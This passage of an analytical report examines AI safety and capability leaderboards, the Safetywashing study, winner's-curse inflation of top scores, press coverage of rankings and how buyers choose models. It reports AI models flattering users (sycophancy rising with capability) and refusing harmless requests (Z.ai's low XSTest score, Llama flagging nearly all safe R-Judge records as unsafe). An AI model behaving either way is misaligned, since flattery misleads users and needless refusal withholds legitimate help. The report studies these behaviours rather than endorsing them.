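| Z.ai | 54.5 (4th) | 0.81 (6th) | – | D- (5th) |
| Alibaba | 56.3 (5th) | 0.98 (1st) | – | D- (6th) |
| xAI | 47.1 (3rd) | 0.87 (joint 4th) | – | F (7th) |
| DeepSeek | 60.2 (7th) | 0.80 (7th) | – | F (8th) |
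| Mistral | 69.3 (8th) | 0.67 (8th) | Fair | F (9th) |

Anthropic and OpenAI rank in the top three on the Risk Index, HELM Safety and the AI Safety Index, and DeepSeek and Mistral rank in the last two places on each. For the eight developers with scores on all three, the rank correlation (1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order) is 0.79 between the Risk Index and the AI Safety Index, and 0.66 between HELM Safety and each of the other two.

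That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could see the other two sets of scores when they chose their grades, and eight developers is a very small sample. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety scores across seven models, which looked like a trade-off. When they tested 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

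Alibaba's standing varies the most across the scoreboards. Its Qwen model refused almost every direct harmful request on HELM Safety, scoring 0.99 on HarmBench. But it scored 99.5 out of 100 on the Risk Index's virology test, which implies it answered nearly every hazardous question, and it was badly overconfident. The company's D- has more to do with missing documents, since it has published no safety framework and didn't return the questionnaire. Its best grade, a C-, was in the domain that includes benchmark scores.

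xAI's Grok shows how much the style of questioning matters. It scored 0.91 on HarmBench, where HELM's testers make each harmful request directly. On Agent Red Teaming, where attackers try to trick the model, it scored 90.1, close to the worst result. Grok still came third on the Risk Index because it did well on the virology test and had the best score on TextQuests Harm. The reviewers gave xAI an F for current harms largely because of something no benchmark in the table covers, reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of real people, including children.

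A company's grade can fall while its models' scores rise. AIR-Bench, another Stanford benchmark, measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies. xAI scored 0.40 on it in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) and 0.77 with a newer model six months later. xAI's overall grade fell from a D to an F over roughly the same period.

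Google's place on HELM Safety depends on a result that is probably a mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on BBQ, a three-option test on which blind guessing would score about 0.33. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.96, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). The scoring software most likely could not read the new model's answers. The published average of 0.87 leaves out the zero. Including it would lower the average to 0.70 and put Google seventh. The company does better on the AI Safety Index because it has a published safety framework, outside testing and strong watermarking of AI-generated content.

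Z.ai's model has the highest AIR-Bench score of the eight, 0.94, and the lowest on XSTest, 0.46. AIR-Bench contains no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get full marks there but lose marks on XSTest. Excessive refusal may well explain part of the gap, although this doesn't fit the model's 0.81 on SimpleSafetyTests, where refusing everything would also earn full marks.

### Safety or just capability?

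Safety scoreboards could agree because they all measure the models' capability rather than their safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, tested this possibility in *Safetywashing* (2024). The title is a term for passing off gains in capability as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, and put them in a grid, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled each column to have the same average and spread. A method called principal component analysis then found the set of weights, PC1, that captured as much as possible of the difference between models. Multiplying a model's scores by those weights and adding them up gave it a single capability score:

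Capability score of model i = (B · PC1)ᵢ

This number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the grid. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher meant safer. They counted correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

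| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| BBQ, clear questions | Stereotypes, when the text gives the answer | 77% |
| Chatbot Arena | Human preference | 62% |
| Calibration error on MMLU | Whether confidence matches accuracy | 20% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resistance to tricks that people wrote | −31% |
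| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Stereotypes, when the text doesn't give the answer | −37% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. A developer could improve its scores on these by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work. But more capable models were more likely to flatter users, and they knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

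The choice of formula can matter as much as the subject of the test. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time with a stated confidence of 95%, and another is right 60% of the time with a stated confidence of 60%. Both have a calibration error of zero because their confidence matches their accuracy. The Brier score, another common measure, adds a term for how uncertain the answers are. In this case it equals p × (1 − p), where p is the share of right answers. Lower is better, so the less capable model, at 0.24, looks about five times worse than the other, at 0.05. Among real models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for calibration error.

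A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit, but the developer can't credit its safety team with the improvement. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't show that a test is any good either, since random numbers would have one too.

In later work, Wang and colleagues ran four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that act by using software, on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, the model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Under one metric, R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU scores. Under another, which counted only how often the model recognised safe records, the correlation was 0.16. Whether R-Judge looked like a measure of capability therefore depended on the metric.

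R-Judge's official metric, F1, has a worse problem, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would outscore five of the 21 real models. F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The program would catch every unsafe record, and about 52.7% of its warnings would be correct, since that is the share of records that are unsafe. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527 = 0.69.

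Incapable models can also look safe. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks. It was also one of the weakest at science questions, and it labelled 96% of R-Judge's safe records as unsafe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so Llama's score may reflect incompetence more than good behaviour. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark and treat their results as exploratory.

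### Is a single safety grade worth having?

A summary grade from a common scoreboard makes it harder for developers to choose their own tests. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 were used to evaluate leading models. With so many available, a company can publish results from the ones that flatter it. A letter grade is also simple enough for customers and newspapers to use. Repeating the assessment can show change over time. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from its previous edition, and Meta moved from sixth place to fourth between the two.

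The main objection is that safety depends on who is using a model and for what. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of chemistry, where the knowledge that makes a model a good tutor also makes it useful to someone planning harm. A school and a research laboratory need different balances of usefulness and risk, so no single set of weights could suit both.

Mistral makes a related complaint in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), saying that the Future of Life Institute's approach penalises developers that let customers download and adapt their models, since those customers can add their own safety controls. AILuminate's results give this some support, as Mistral Large was rated "Fair" on its own and "Good" with a filter on its output. But many customers will use the model as it comes, and in that form Mistral's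 model came last on both the Risk Index and HELM Safety. A company that releases a model openly can also still publish a safety framework or answer a questionnaire.

A single grade is most useful for identifying companies that do badly almost everywhere, as Mistral does, and much less useful for comparing models from companies in the middle. Google's C and Alibaba's D- reasonably reflect how much each company has done and disclosed, but they don't show that Gemini is safer to use than Qwen, which scored higher on HELM Safety.

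## What gets lost when a ranking becomes a headline?

Headlines about AI rankings nearly always name the winner, but they less often mention how small the lead was or what the test measured. Journalists are only partly to blame, since aggregators write headlines too, and some reporters have been more careful than the aggregators they covered.

### A one-point lead

On 28 October 2026, Artificial Analysis announced that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was "the new #1" on its Intelligence Index. The text of the post gives Carbon's score, 59, but not those of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which the company had scored at 58 and 57 a day earlier. Artificial Analysis rounds its scores, so Carbon's lead over Opus 5.5 could have been between almost zero and almost two points.

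The post describes Carbon's limits further down. Carbon came first on four of the nine tests, and those four make up 45% of the index. It did not lead in coding or knowledge work, and only selected users could try it. In a passage about cost, the company says Carbon and Opus 5.5 have "comparable overall intelligence", which would have been a more accurate headline.

Several outlets reported the win without the margin. 박 (2026), in *구글 '제미나이4 카본', 프런티어 AI 1위…오픈AI·앤트로픽 제쳐*, told Korean readers in the headline that Carbon was number one in frontier AI and had overtaken OpenAI and Anthropic. Levytam (2026), in *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Tops AI Intelligence Ranking*, gave Carbon's score beneath the headline but not its rivals' scores. The headline of 快科技's *谷歌最强模型Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布* (2026) ended with "back to world number one!", while the one-point lead appeared only in the text.

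Other articles did better. The opening summary of LeMagIT's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) reported that the model led "d'un petit point", by one small point, and offered no real economic advantage. 虎嗅网's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) opened with a list of key points that included the lead of one to two points, the restricted access, and the fact that Carbon hallucinated more than Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Argon.

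In *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, Martindale (2026) used the word "narrowly" to show that the margin was small, but the same headline wrongly described Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate. Artificial Analysis had ranked it second, behind Argon. A reader who wanted the Google model least likely to hallucinate would have chosen Carbon instead of Argon.

Carbon soon lost first place. By 18 November, three newer models had overtaken it, according to Artificial Analysis. Carbon's score had risen from 59 to 60 in three weeks, probably because of small updates to the index, and that one-point change was as large as the lead that had produced the headlines.

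### The same model at 57 and at 30

Google's previous win was clearer. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 57, against 53 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 51 for GPT-5.2, and came first on six of the ten tests then in the index. *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, covered the result under a headline as blunt as any of Carbon's, but its text gave scores for the runners-up, the cost of running each model through the tests, and the areas where Gemini trailed, including users' preferences.

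By April, according to 虎嗅网, Gemini 3.1 Pro was sharing first place with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. By the end of September, its score on the Artificial Analysis index was 30, down from 57. Artificial Analysis had revised the index in the meantime, so the drop does not mean that the model had become worse.

A score on the index means little without the version number, which few general readers would think to look for. Argon beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 23 points on September's version, and Carbon beat Argon by nine on October's. But a reader who remembered February's 57 and then saw Carbon's 59 might conclude that Google had barely improved in eight months.

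Scores can also change when the questions stay the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of the language models that grade its tests. Most models' index scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. The order at the top did not change, because the company rescored every model. Still, anyone comparing Muse Spark 1.2's old score with its new one would have seen an improvement that came from the graders, not the model.

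### A tie that survived, and a headline that ignored it

In the week to 15 November, Carbon entered Arena's overall ranking with 1526 points to Argon's 1522. IT之家's short weekly report on the rankings, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), explained that this gap was within the margin of error and that the two models shared first place. A four-point gap implies that voters would choose Carbon over Argon about 50.6% of the time.

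In a standing note in the report, the editors also explain that the scores reflect users' preferences rather than an absolute test of ability. They tell readers to treat any gap within the margin of error as a tie and not to compare scores from different Arena rankings. All of this fits into a routine news item, but the headline was that Carbon had stormed to the top on its debut.

### Grades for companies, headlines about chatbots

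The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is harder to summarize in a headline. It grades companies, but most readers know the products better and can easily mistake a company's grade for a grade of its products.

The clearest example is The Independent's coverage of the December 2025 edition, which graded eight companies. The headline, *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study*, puts "most harmful" in quotation marks, but nobody uses the phrase in the text, and the article never identifies a most harmful AI. Alibaba Cloud had the lowest overall grade, which reflected its safety practices rather than a count of harm done by its models. A photo caption adds to the confusion by stating that researchers rated apps such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The text more accurately discusses the firms' lack of safeguards and oversight, but it doesn't explain what evidence the grades were based on.

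Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, covered the same edition and made clear that a panel had graded companies using public material and survey responses. But the headline called the whole exercise an "existential safety index", although existential safety was only one of the categories. It also named xAI among the companies with some of the worst grades possible, which was true for existential safety, but xAI came fourth of the eight companies overall.

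Axios led its coverage of the Summer 2026 edition with the finding that companies had weakened their safety commitments, rather than with the ranking. It reported Anthropic's first place and its grade of only C+ in the same sentence. It also noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns.

Only eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the scores "are not certifications of how safely individual models perform". It advised companies buying AI to treat the index as a guide to a supplier's governance and to ask separately for test results and incident procedures.

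| Report | Edition | Makes clear that companies were graded | Explains the evidence | Warns that grades don't certify models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Independent | December 2025 | In the text, but not in the headline or caption | No | No |
| Kulp | December 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Axios | Summer 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| eWEEK | Summer 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Without that warning, a reader could take xAI's F in the summer edition as a grade for Grok, which ranked third of eight on the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index.

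### Why the winner's score is usually too high

Even an accurate report of a winning score tends to overstate how good the winning model is. A model's score depends partly on which questions are in the test, and the model that finishes first is more likely than the others to have been lucky with them. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

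Suppose five models are equally good, and each would score 70% if the supply of questions were unlimited. The actual test has a standard error of 1.5 points, which is a typical amount for luck to move a score up or down. A pass-or-fail test would need about 930 questions to be that precise. If luck affects each model independently, the highest of five scores will on average be about 1.16 standard errors above the truth:

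70 + (1.16 × 1.5) = 71.7

The same reasoning gives an average score for every place on the leaderboard.

| Place | True score | Average published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 70 | 71.7 |
| 2nd | 70 | 70.7 |
| 3rd | 70 | 70.0 |
| 4th | 70 | 69.3 |
| 5th | 70 | 68.3 |

Although the five models are equally good, the winner leads the runner-up by a point on average and beats the last model by about 3.5. If the tester wrote a new set of questions, that winner would average 70 and have a one-in-five chance of winning again. The effect is stronger with more models. With 20 equally good models, the apparent winner would average 72.8. In practice, models tend to miss the same questions, which weakens the effect. If the five models' scores had a correlation of 0.5, the winner would average 71.2.

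*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 14 real leaderboards from five families of benchmarks, which cover software repair, customer service, following instructions and the quality of written answers. "SOTA" is short for "state of the art", the usual term for a record score. The leaderboards did not include Arena or the Intelligence Index.

Their correction estimates how much luck adds to the first-place score. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks, they drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked the models on those tasks alone. They then measured how far the winning model's score in that draw exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They did this 5,000 times, averaged the excess, and scaled it down because a smaller draw is noisier than the full test.

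They also recorded where each model finished in every draw. If a model's middle 80% of finishes ran from first to sixth, its range was 1 to 6. They grouped together models whose ranges had at least one place in common, since the benchmark could not reliably put them in order. Five of the 14 leaderboards show how much the results varied:

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected top score | Models in the leading group |
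|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| LiveBench (following instructions) | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench (airline customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| WildBench (answers to real users' requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |
| Tau2-Bench (telecoms customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |

The leading group contained more than one model on 12 of the 14 leaderboards. The correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven leaderboards. Top scores were most inflated on short tests, and halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

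The gap between first and third place in a ranking can be very small. In the February 2026 data for SWE-bench Verified, two entries shared the lead with 396 of 500 tasks solved, and the next solved 394. The joint leaders each came first in about 30% of the draws, and the third entry did so in 26%. A headline about the best AI model would also have left out that both leaders ran on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, inside different software.

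New records are even less secure. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, typically by 0.8 points. Xu and colleagues later estimated that luck was adding 0.9 points to the leaders' scores, and seven of the 13 increases were smaller than that.

The correction held up well in testing. Each benchmark was split in half at random, and the winner on one half was rescored on the other. On average across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was off by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. The method assumes that a benchmark's tasks are a random sample of the work it represents, and it can't detect whether a developer has trained a model on the questions. A more cautious analysis also produces a larger leading group. Using the middle 95% of finishes instead of the middle 80% increases SWE-bench Verified's group from 13 to 24.

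Carbon's lead over Opus 5.5 looks fragile by the same reasoning. Under the task counts and weights in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a model would gain a whole index point by solving four more of the 40 physics problems or about five more of the 70 science tasks. Scores also vary between repeated runs. The founders gave a margin of about one point either way for an earlier version of the index, which implies a margin of about 1.4 points for the difference between two scores. Carbon's lead was therefore probably too small to survive a rerun reliably, even with the same questions, though February's four-point lead was large enough.

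### The scores that developers choose to announce

An index at least scores every model on the same tests, while journalists who work from a developer's own launch post have much less to compare. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) identifies 231 benchmarks mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025.

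Of those benchmarks, 146, or 63%, were each used by only one developer, and 89 appeared in the announcement of just one model. Only about 17 were used by six or more developers. The most popular, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in 47% of the announcements analysed, and the tenth most popular in about 25%. A reporter comparing two launch posts could easily find few scores in common.

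Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 54% of the announcements that used it presented it as a programming test. Others listed it under reasoning or the ability to act as an agent, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A journalist who copied those labels would report the same result as evidence of different abilities.

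The data cover a single year, so they can't show how much the selection changes from year to year, but they suggest that it changes quickly, since 72% of the benchmarks were no more than three years old and 28% came out in 2025. Over the year, announcements featured mathematics and coding less often and tests of agents more often. Doubts about quality seem to have had little effect on the selection. In July 2025 the research group FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of that benchmark's mentions in launch posts came after the report.

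Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks largely to tell a story of progress. Their study covers companies' advertising, which many reporters see first, but not model cards, the technical documents where developers often publish more complete results.

It is unclear how many journalists repeat benchmark rankings uncritically. The media research that Baack and colleagues review covers AI news in general and includes no systematic study of how journalists report benchmarks. One analysis they cite found that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that reporters often take these sources' claims at face value. Another, of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil, found that reporting did not necessarily feed the hype. The headlines about Carbon and the AI Safety Index are examples of what can go wrong, but there are too few of them to establish how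 often such problems occur.

### What fits in a short report

A headline has no room for a methodology section, but it can fit the most useful details. "Narrowly" adds only one word. "Gemini 4 Carbon edges Claude Opus 5.5 by one point on AI capability index" includes both the margin and the property tested in 14 words, compared with 25 words in the Tom's Hardware headline.

Naming the property tested matters most when the result concerns reliability or safety. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* did this well. Its headline named reliability and included the fact that hallucination rates remained high, so even someone who read only the headline would have known that the winner had a serious weakness. For the AI Safety Index, "Anthropic gets top grade for safety practices, a C+" would be similarly informative.

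Ties are harder to report, partly because the aggregator has to declare them first. Arena declares ties, and Epoch AI publishes lower and upper bounds beside each score in its capability index, so reporters can see when two models' ranges overlap. The text of Artificial Analysis's post about Carbon gives no margin of error, so a journalist would have had to look for one elsewhere.

A tie can also mislead, because it means the test could not separate the models, and one may still be better. A newspaper would gain little by reporting that 13 entries share first place on SWE-bench Verified, especially when the leaders will soon change. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led its index for about a year from March 2023, but no model since has stayed on top for much more than three months.

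In Carbon's case, a tie would have been the better story. On 27 October, Google's best model on the index was eight points behind Anthropic's. A day later the two companies were roughly level, a much bigger change than the one-point lead in the headlines.

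## Do buyers and researchers choose models by their rank?

Few buyers or researchers say they simply pick the top-ranked model. Buyers say they use rankings to draw up a shortlist, and researchers mostly ask their colleagues. Usage records are consistent with this, since most of the work businesses send to AI models goes to ones that score well below the leader. But these sources don't show what people would have chosen without the rankings, so rankings may matter more than they seem to.

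### What technology chiefs say

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 chief information officers in 15 industries and spoke to more than two dozen buyers for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*. The researchers work for a16z, a venture capital firm with stakes in Arena and OpenAI.

They report that companies increasingly use external benchmarks such as Arena's as a first filter, similar to the Magic Quadrant, a chart from the research firm Gartner that sorts software suppliers into four groups and that many companies consult before buying. The companies then test the shortlisted models on their own data and ask staff for their opinions. One executive said, "It's hard to pick without really trialing things".

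Buyers also consider things other than rank. Security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability since the previous year's survey, and one executive explained that "for most tasks, all the models perform well enough now". For simple internal jobs, companies often bought whatever was cheapest. Many executives said they had bought ChatGPT for their company because employees already liked it.

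A company may also keep a model long after others have overtaken it. Executives said their staff had written pages of instructions for one model, and switching to another would take a lot of engineering time. Many companies were not using the best models in the first place. Among OpenAI's customers, 67% ran at least one of its less advanced models in their products or operations, compared with 41% of Google's and 27% of Anthropic's.

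### What eight researchers say

In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers: five PhD students, a master's student and two postdoctoral researchers. Three worked on language processing, the field that builds and studies language models. The others worked on privacy and computer systems, on how people use computers, or in an interdisciplinary area.

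| What they said | Researchers, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| They relied mainly on recommendations from peers | 7 |
| Companies can tune their models to fixed benchmarks | 7 |
| Leaderboards should show cost | 7 |
| They had known little or nothing about leaderboards | 5 |
| They used leaderboards to narrow their options | 3 |
| Reviewers expected comparisons with the best models | 3 |

One researcher estimated that 90% of their model use came from recommendations. Another chose ChatGPT because it was the first model to become popular in the lab. Several waited for others to try a new model before using it themselves.

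Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide, which is a stronger claim than their counts support. They recorded this attitude in six, and only three described using a leaderboard to narrow their options. Five had barely known that leaderboards existed, so they are unlikely to have relied on them.

The interviews may also have created some of the opinions they recorded. All eight researchers preferred rankings based on votes, like Arena's, to rankings based on fixed tests. But the interviewer had shown them a short visual guide to the two types, and at least one was seeing leaderboards for the first time. A preference formed during an interview is weak evidence of how someone chooses models.

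Rank mattered most when the researchers wanted to publish. All three language researchers said that reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the best available models, and one had been asked why they did not use a larger model, which they could not afford to run. The researchers in other fields reported no such pressure. A leaderboard can therefore influence which models researchers include in a paper, even if they use other models for their daily work.

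Artificial Analysis or Arena already publishes some of what the researchers asked for, such as prices, margins of error and hallucination rates. One researcher said there was a huge need for leaderboards, but "it's just not actually impacting the people it's supposed to impact". If computer scientists can miss these rankings, most of the general public probably doesn't know them either.

### How far small samples can go

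Sadeghi recruited the eight researchers through his own university's computer science department and by asking participants to suggest others, and he already knew some of them. Five of the eight knew little about leaderboards. Even if they had been a random sample of computer scientists, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the profession that knows little about leaderboards would run from 24% to 91%.

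The a16z survey is larger, but still too small to measure change reliably. The share of companies using five or more models rose from 29% to 37% in a year. If each year's survey had 100 respondents, the margin of error on that eight-point rise would be about 13 points, so chance could explain it.

Interviews are better for learning why people choose a model than for estimating how many people share those reasons. A researcher might trust a labmate over a leaderboard, for example, or an executive might keep an old model because of the instructions written for it. Interviews also depend on memory and candour. An executive who bought a model because it ranked first may prefer to describe the careful trial that came afterwards.

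### What customers actually use

Usage records avoid that problem. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) analyses data from two companies that sell access to AI models. One is OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. The other is Microsoft, which sells access through its cloud computing service, Azure, and employs two of the four researchers.

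| | OpenRouter | Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Nearly all those on sale to developers | Those Microsoft hosts, mainly OpenAI's |
| Customers | Mostly app developers and start-ups | Probably more established companies |
| Usage data | January to December 2025 | July 2023 to June 2025 |
| Level of detail | Mostly totals for each model | Each firm's use of each model |

Both companies measure use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The researchers matched the OpenRouter data with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combined eight tests at the time. They found scores for only 49% of the models, but those models handled 87% of the tokens.

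Customers moved to higher-scoring models during 2025. In January, half of tokens went to models scoring about 30 or less, and by December that midpoint had risen to 44. But in December the best model scored more than 70 on that version of the index, while nine-tenths of tokens went to models scoring about 60 or less.

The scores also varied by task. The models people used for programming averaged 51, compared with 47 for science, 37 for trivia and 32 for translation. A developer translating product descriptions may gain nothing from a model that can solve research-level physics problems.

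Legal work is more worrying because an invented court case can do a lot of damage. OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $0.16 per million input tokens for legal work, slightly less than for translation and far below the $1.40 they paid for search engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher in search results). This suggests that customers don't always pay more where mistakes are serious. A cheap model can still be reliable, but it's impossible to tell from the price or the index score whether these models were.

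Price depends only loosely on the index score. Across 152 models, the score accounted for about 10% of the variation in price, measured on a logarithmic scale. A model that scored ten points higher cost about 48% more on average. Whether a model was open made a much bigger difference. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 87% less than closed models with the same score.

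Most customers still paid the dollar. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the index may miss something that matters to customers, or that customers may value open models less because of weaker brands, privacy worries or poorer support. Reliability could be part of what the index misses, since the index measures it so little.

Customers also seemed to have loyalties that a ranking would not predict. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its use grew almost exactly as fast as use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost very little. If customers had simply followed the rankings, more of them would have switched from rival developers' models.

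In a later version for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis again find from OpenRouter data that no single model dominates across uses and that demand for intelligence varies widely.

### One model or seven?

The Azure records seem to contradict what companies say in surveys. The share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% two years later, but most of those firms still sent more than 90% of their tokens to one model. By contrast, 37% of the executives in the a16z survey said they used five or more models, and International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026) cites a report by the technology company F5 that puts the average at seven.

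Both can be true, because a survey that counts models gives a rarely used one as much weight as the main one. Suppose a firm sends 95% of its tokens to one model and 1% to each of five others. It uses six models, but economists can also calculate an "effective number" by squaring each share, adding up the squares and dividing one by the total:

1 ÷ (0.95² + 5 × 0.01²) = 1.1

By that measure, the firm uses barely more than one model. Demirer and colleagues think most firms with several models are experimenting with all but their main one, much as the a16z executives described trying out a shortlist.

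The Azure data probably exaggerate the concentration, though, because Azure did not offer Anthropic's models during the period studied. A firm that used GPT-4o through Azure and Claude through Amazon would appear to use only GPT-4o.

### The rise of open-weight models in 2026

The 2025 figures for open-weight models are out of date. Demirer and colleagues found that these models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. The paper's introduction describes the share as consistently below 30%, which doesn't match the August figure. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* puts the share at 31% for the first week of that December. By the week of 23 November 2026, the share had reached 78%.

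Spending changed much less. OpenRouter customers still spend nearly three-quarters of their money on closed models. These models account for about a quarter of the tokens, so they cost roughly nine times as much per token as open-weight models.

Large companies seem to have moved more slowly. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that open models' share of business use rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending was only 4%. Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, which sells closed models, but on OpenRouter, too, open models have a larger share of use than of spending.

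Part of the growth on OpenRouter comes from measuring use in tokens. Agents reread their earlier work at every step of a task, and in October their average request had 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a request from a person. By November, agents accounted for 79% of the tokens but only 21% of the requests. A few developers running agents on a cheap model can therefore use more tokens than many people chatting with an expensive one.

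The most-used models on OpenRouter in early December, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, were completely different from the leaders of the Intelligence Index:

| Place | Most used on OpenRouter, early December | Highest on the Intelligence Index, November |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 2nd | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 3rd | GLM 5.3 Flash | Gemini 4 Neon |

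None of the index's top three was among OpenRouter's ten most-used models. Claude Opus 5.5, which had briefly led the index in October, was fourth on OpenRouter. It processed 9.8 trillion tokens in a week, about an eighth of the leader's 77.8 trillion.

Capability may still have mattered, since OpenRouter attributes much of the growth to open-weight models becoming good enough to run agents. Customers may choose the cheapest model that meets a certain standard.

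### Why usage can't show what a ranking does

If customers use a ranking to set a minimum score, it could determine what they buy without any sign of this in the usage data. Suppose a company considers only models that score at least 50 on the index. The leader scores 65 and costs $10 per million tokens, a second model scores 52 and costs $1, and a third scores 48 and costs 50 cents. The company buys the second. In the usage data, it appears to ignore the rankings because it chose a model 13 points below the leader, but without the index it might have bought the third.

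Even if high-scoring models were the most popular, their scores would not necessarily be the reason. A model that writes better code will probably do better on coding tests and also appeal to programmers who have never seen a leaderboard. Developers also tend to advertise a new model heavily when they publish its scores, and they may discount it or make it the default in their own products. Any of these could increase its use.

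Demirer and colleagues say that the ideal experiment for their purposes would give randomly chosen customers access to a new model and withhold it from others. That would show which models the new one replaces. An experiment to measure the effect of a ranking would have to give everyone access to the same models and vary only the information about them.

OpenRouter would be a good place to try this, because its rankings page already includes a section on benchmarks. It could hide that section from a random half of its customers and compare which models the two halves bought. If 10% of customers chose a particular model with the section hidden and 12% chose it with the section shown, a test with about 3,800 customers in each half would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenRouter says it has millions of developers.

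The same experiment could test OpenRouter's own usage ranking, which may also attract customers. People who trust their peers, as most of the researchers in Sadeghi's study did, might be swayed more by what other developers use than by a test score. A popular model could then stay popular partly because it tops the list.

Without an experiment, researchers could look for times when a model's score changed but the model did not. For example, on 27 October 2026 the new version of the Intelligence Index ranked GPT-6 Astra above Gemini 4 Argon, after the two had been tied. If customers follow the index, Argon's use should have fallen relative to Astra's soon afterwards. But Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon the next day, which might have drawn attention away from Argon anyway. Researchers would need to study many such revisions to separate the effect of the scores from that of other news.

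### An experiment on trust

Sadeghi and colleagues say that controlled experiments and studies of how leaderboards affect actual choices still need to be done. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues ran a related randomised experiment, reported in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), to test whether information about an AI system's weaknesses changes how much people trust it.

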